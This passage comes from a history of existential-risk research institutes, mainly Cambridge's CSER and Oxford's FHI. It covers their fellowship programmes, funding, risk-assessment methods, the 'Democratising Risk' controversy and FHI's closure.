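The institutes also needed new researchers, and FHI trained some of its own. From 2018 its Research Scholars Programme gave promising young people two years at the institute, because FHI had found that many applicants for its jobs were too narrow in their interests. CSER had a much smaller scheme, with four visiting researchers in the summer of 2019. One of them, Gruetzemacher, worked on Avin's game.

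A separate group, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), took on most of the student training in Cambridge. Nandini Shiralkar founded it in April 2021 as a project at the university, and its main activity was a paid summer fellowship. In its announcement for 2022, CERI offered ten weeks in Cambridge with a stipend of £5,600, free college accommodation, food and travel. Each fellow would have a weekly meeting with a mentor and a desk in CERI's city-centre office.

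CERI hoped to take 20 to 30 people, and welcomed undergraduates and any project directly relevant to existential risk. One commenter on a later announcement reported 650 applications for 24 places. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, so many were probably doing research for the first time.

Students alone ran some of CERI's projects, including an introductory course on existential risks, but the fellowship was too large for that, so they ran it with full-time organisers. In December 2022 the group split along roughly these lines. In *Announcing ERA*, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), a new non-profit project, said that it would run the fellowship from 2023 and that CERI would go back to being a university student group with local events such as HackX.

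Shiralkar said ERA took the new name because the field already had groups called CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI, which people kept confusing, and because dropping "Cambridge" would let it run programmes elsewhere. One reader replied that he would have kept "Cambridge" for its prestige, much as Price had wanted the university's name for CSER ten years earlier. ERA compromised by calling its 2023 programme, now eight weeks long, the ERA Cambridge Fellowship.

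Open Philanthropy paid for much of this. The EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* entry puts its support at about $1.75 million by December 2023. That is about six times what Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended for CSER. The entry cites a 2022 grant page for CERI's summer programme and a 2023 one for ERA's fellowship.

In March 2024 ERA advertised a "Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship", a name that suggests it had narrowed its focus to AI. This is the latest ERA programme in the Forum's entry, which does not cover either group's work in 2026.

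CSER's own contribution to CERI and ERA is hard to identify. The announcements don't mention any money, office space or staff from CSER, and CERI had its own office. Some mentors may well have come from CSER, the obvious place in Cambridge to look for them, but CERI promised only "a researcher working in a related field" and named nobody. These accounts also don't mention CSER hiring former fellows. CSER's presence gave students interested in existential risk a good reason to come to Cambridge, but CSER didn't run the programme that paid them to come.

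## How CSER's academic style differed from its peers

CSER and FHI studied the same dangers and often wrote together, but they disagreed about how much a research institute should care about academic respectability. FHI's researchers tried to stay apart from ordinary university life, while CSER's founders wanted professors and politicians to take the subject seriously. Some CSER researchers also came to reject the way Bostrom and Ord analysed risk, although one of their closest allies in this worked at FHI.

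### Working habits

According to Sandberg, FHI gave little weight to credentials, mainstream acceptance or university politics. It held few planning meetings, tolerated eccentrics and hired people on two- or three-year contracts, perhaps 30% of which it extended. The short contracts let it take chances on unusual candidates. But FHI could not ignore academic convention entirely, especially when it was short of money. Its researchers produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, some on subjects they thought less important, to satisfy funders and the faculty.

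CSER put more effort than its peers into methods that outsiders would recognise. The University of Cambridge highlights its expertise in structured expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for their judgement, with safeguards against bias, when there is too little data for a forecast. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), which includes much of CSER's work, describes one version, the horizon scan, in which specialists from different fields pool what they know about emerging threats and then sort, check and analyse it together.

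CSER also sought influence outside universities. Dasgupta used expert elicitation in organising a workshop on climate ethics with two papal academies at the Vatican, and CSER says the workshops it helped run there contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change. In Britain, CSER helped students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers, and acted as its secretariat.

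An outside donor who reviewed CSER's output in 2018 pointed to that group, which put into practice a main recommendation of a paper by Natalie Jones, a Cambridge doctoral student, and others. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he was particularly satisfied with this result. He also named *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and a horizon scan of biological engineering, which CSER had presented at a 2017 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. He hoped for more papers that institutions could use and more recommendations that CSER could help carry out, alongside slower academic work on subjects such as biodiversity loss. He was defending his own centre, but the successes he chose show how much he valued practical influence.

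FHI also wanted influence. Its staff spoke to parliamentary committees, and Ord advised the office of the United Nations Secretary-General. FHI and CSER differed in emphasis, most of all in how each treated its own university.

FLI is more of a campaigning organisation. CSER helped organise its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter backing research on safe and beneficial AI. In March 2023 FLI published another open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh signed it. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. FLI's home page now has the slogan "Fighting for a human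 future" and a link for visitors who want to take action.

A university centre can't easily campaign like this in its own name, though its staff can sign letters as individuals. GCRI doesn't answer to a university, but it has remained a small think tank.

### One volcano, two methods

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the probability that each major hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put it at about 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcanic eruption, about 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human values, and 1 in 6 for all hazards combined.

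A figure like the one for volcanoes can come from a simple calculation. If eruptions on this scale happen about once every 20,000 years, the chance of one in any given century is about 1 in 200. If one in fifty of them would permanently damage humanity's prospects, the chance of such damage in a century is about 1 in 10,000. Geologists can estimate how often the eruptions happen from old deposits, but the share that would do permanent damage is largely a judgement about how modern societies would cope with something they have never experienced.

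In 2018, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees and three co-authors instead classified global catastrophes by the critical system under threat, the way the harm spreads, and the failures that stop people from preventing or limiting it. An analyst using their scheme might start with a much smaller eruption beside a busy shipping strait. Ash and debris could close the strait and cut the undersea cables beneath it. The harm would then spread through late deliveries and lost communications, and would be worse if companies had no other route and governments had no plan.

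Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole took this approach when they mapped active volcanoes against important manufacturing and transport sites. According to Beard and Hobson's summary of the paper, an eruption's damage is not simply proportional to its size, and a fairly weak eruption in the wrong place could cause harm worldwide. The 2010 Icelandic eruption was small by geological standards but closed much of Europe's airspace for days.

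Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas made a related proposal, also in 2018. They considered hazard, vulnerability and exposure, which is whatever puts people in a hazard's path. Dependence on a single group of factories is a vulnerability, and building those factories near a volcano creates the exposure. A company can't stop an eruption, but it can keep spare stock or build elsewhere. The three were legal scholars in Copenhagen when they wrote the paper, and Maas joined CSER only later, so it is better described as work that CSER researchers took up than as CSER's own.

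Ord's figures let a funder compare hazards. On his estimates, AI is a thousand times more dangerous than supervolcanoes. The systems approach is better for finding weak points that somebody could fix, but it doesn't rank the dangers. A blocked strait would threaten civilisation only after a long chain of further failures, and the approach doesn't show that this could happen.

Cremer and Kemp give an example of a risk that is hard to assess by estimating the probability of each hazard separately. Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or an eruption then stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly. Most of the danger would come from the combination, and an analyst who assessed each hazard alone would miss it.

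The institutes differed less clearly than the methods did. Ord allowed for "risk factors" that make other catastrophes more likely. Ten years before his book, he wrote a paper with Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand arguing that the chance of a mistake in the theory or arithmetic behind a very small probability can be larger than the probability itself. Rees, a founder of CSER, has put the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at 1 in 2, a cruder estimate than any of Ord's.

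### *Democratising Risk*

The sharpest criticism of FHI's way of thinking was *Democratising Risk*, which Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published as equal authors in December 2021. They argued that one framework, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominated the field and made its advice unreliable and possibly dangerous.

In the opening chapter of the 2024 anthology, a history of the field, SJ Beard of CSER and the philosopher Emile Torres explain where this framework came from. Novelists and artists were the first to imagine human extinction without gods, and scientists began to worry about it seriously in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Around 2000, a group of transhumanists, who hoped to improve human beings through technology, drew these worries together. They feared that uncontrolled AI would destroy both humanity and the future they wanted. Effective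 altruists later brought money and recruits, and the field was also joined by researchers who accepted the danger but not the transhumanists' reasons. Beard and Torres think this history still affects the field, which pays particular attention to technologies that many of its members also want to develop.

Cremer and Kemp define the techno-utopian approach by three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that becoming or creating beings beyond present humans is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the belief that people should maximise total well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. Strong longtermism is the belief that, in at least some situations, people should choose whatever will have the best effects on the far future. Together, these beliefs imply that losing a technologically advanced future would be the worst thing that could happen.

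Bostrom gives an example in which there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will exist in the future, which gives an expected 10⁵² people. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth 10³² lives. On this reasoning, a tiny and very uncertain reduction in risk outweighs saving everyone alive today. Cremer and Kemp accept that expected value is useful in theory, but object to relying on it when both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes are guesses.

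Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. Under Bostrom's definition, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never have reached technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to reject this conclusion.

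They acknowledge that a minority view can still be correct, but they worry that a small group, paid largely by very rich donors and based mainly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, was advising governments on risks that everyone would have to bear.

Cremer and Kemp argue that if most of the danger comes from new inventions, stopping some of them is an obvious option. Leading authors had dismissed this as impossible or undesirable, preferring to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anybody can tell years in advance which technologies will prove protective and which dangerous, and they see no reason to think this would be easier than a ban.

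Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might by default let small groups destroy civilisation. Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance as a defence, including "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear. Cremer and Kemp reply that such a system could produce the permanent tyranny that longtermists themselves fear.

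Cremer and Kemp proposed that researchers study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which futures are good. They also wanted researchers to state their moral assumptions and borrow methods from climate science and disaster research. Most importantly, they wanted the field to include a wider range of people, and they wanted citizens' assemblies to judge its policy recommendations before governments adopted them.

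### Pressure and replies

Cremer wrote in an accompanying forum post that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. The published version was the 28th, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication because they feared that offending donors would cost the critics and their institutions money. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified.

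Several funders answered in public. William MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, offered to help pay for critical work, and Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had predicted anger from funders had not spoken for it. These promises came after publication, when any other answer would have looked bad. Still, Cremer and Kemp reported fear of lost funding but did not describe any donor withdrawing a grant. The paper didn't make Kemp an outcast at CSER either. He was still writing with colleagues there in 2025, and Beard and Hobson reprinted *Democratising Risk* as the second chapter of their anthology.

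CSER was not united behind the paper. According to Cremer, Ó hÉigeartaigh called it polemical several times. He had advised her and Kemp both to concentrate on one section and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives, advice she found contradictory. He replied that he hadn't read the final version and expected it was much better than the draft he had seen. Cremer and Kemp had also criticised *Future Proof*, which Kemp's CSER colleague Haydn Belfield co-wrote, for recommending research on safe AI instead of delay.

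One grant adviser replied that people with very different values would reach similar priorities. He imagined someone with no interest in transhumanism who wants eight billion ordinary people to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who values future generations at 1% of the present one. With lifetimes of 80 years, about ten trillion people would live in that period. Even at 1%, they would count for as much as 100 billion people in the present generation, or more than twelve times its actual size.

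That is a good argument for preventing extinction, which Cremer and Kemp already agreed many moral theories support. It is a much weaker defence of the rest of the approach. This person has no reason to regard a technological standstill as a catastrophe. He also wouldn't let millions of people die to reduce risk by 10⁻²⁰, because his future is worth about 10¹¹ lives, not 10⁵².

Other readers said that the paper misdescribed attitudes to technology. One wrote that many people who work on AI safety or biosecurity would be delighted to learn that dangerous research could be stopped, and that some had called for bans on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also questioned the paper's historical example, a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification. The source that Cremer and Kemp cited also describes serious technical problems, so the treaty may not be what held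 the technology back.

He was right about the treaty, but the treaty is weak evidence that governments can stop a technology with large profits behind it. The paper was partly right about attitudes. Cremer and Kemp themselves noted that researchers on biological risk were more willing to support bans, and their complaint about AI fits *The Precipice* better than it fits the whole field. The complaint is also dated, because FLI asked for a pause in its 2023 letter, which CSER's executive director signed, and for a ban in its 2025 letter.

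Readers also objected that Bostrom had offered the vulnerable world as a hypothesis, not a description of the present, and had discussed the dangers of surveillance. This is fair, and *Democratising Risk* gives too little weight to his conditions. But Cremer and Kemp had reason to treat the idea as more than a thought experiment, because Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, including that surveillance might have to be in place before the dangerous invention appeared.

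Their case for democracy is the least developed part of the paper. They wrote that democracies make war less likely, but the best-supported finding is narrower, that democracies seldom fight each other. They also didn't explain how an assembly of living citizens would protect people not yet born. They argued that voters won't tolerate catastrophes that might kill them, but that applies only to dangers that are fairly close, and voters could choose to leave more distant risks to their descendants.

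### Oxford and Cambridge

FHI's relations with its university broke down before this argument began. In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. Sandberg describes the years that followed as "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. It took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and one administrator jokingly made that number of emails a unit called "the Oxford". Senior researchers and many junior ones left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

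Sandberg blames FHI as well as the faculty. He admits that FHI invested too little in university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept its informal structure after outgrowing it. He gives only FHI's side, so the faculty may have had other reasons. But he had a motive to blame only Oxford, which makes his admissions more believable.

CSER is still open, and its position in Cambridge has become more conventional. It is part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also contains CFI and a third research centre. CSER's staff teach on a master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience, and the University of Cambridge has advertised for another lecturer on the degree, to start by September 2026 (*Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*). In April 2026 CSER was also recruiting for a project to give civil servants better access to research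 (University of Cambridge, *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)*, 2026). UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, funds the project. CSER and FHI had tried and failed to win public research money in 2013.

Its leadership has been less stable. Connelly left for a post at Columbia University. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* notice offered his successor an initial one-year term, which would give the centre time to argue for a permanent post. Amadae, who came from the University of Helsinki, was still director in May 2026, when Cambridge helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the post has become permanent.

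FHI's indifference to university politics probably contributed to its closure, since Sandberg says so himself, but there is no sign that its research methods did. He complains about hiring rules, paperwork and slow decisions, not about Ord's probabilities or Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

The two institutes also had very different hosts. CSER, the smaller of the two, began in a centre for research across the arts, humanities and social sciences. FHI worked across many disciplines inside a philosophy faculty that made it almost impossible to hire senior people from other fields. Even a more diplomatic FHI might have struggled to spend Open Philanthropy's millions through that faculty. FHI's governance team left Oxford to escape the same restrictions and has done well since.
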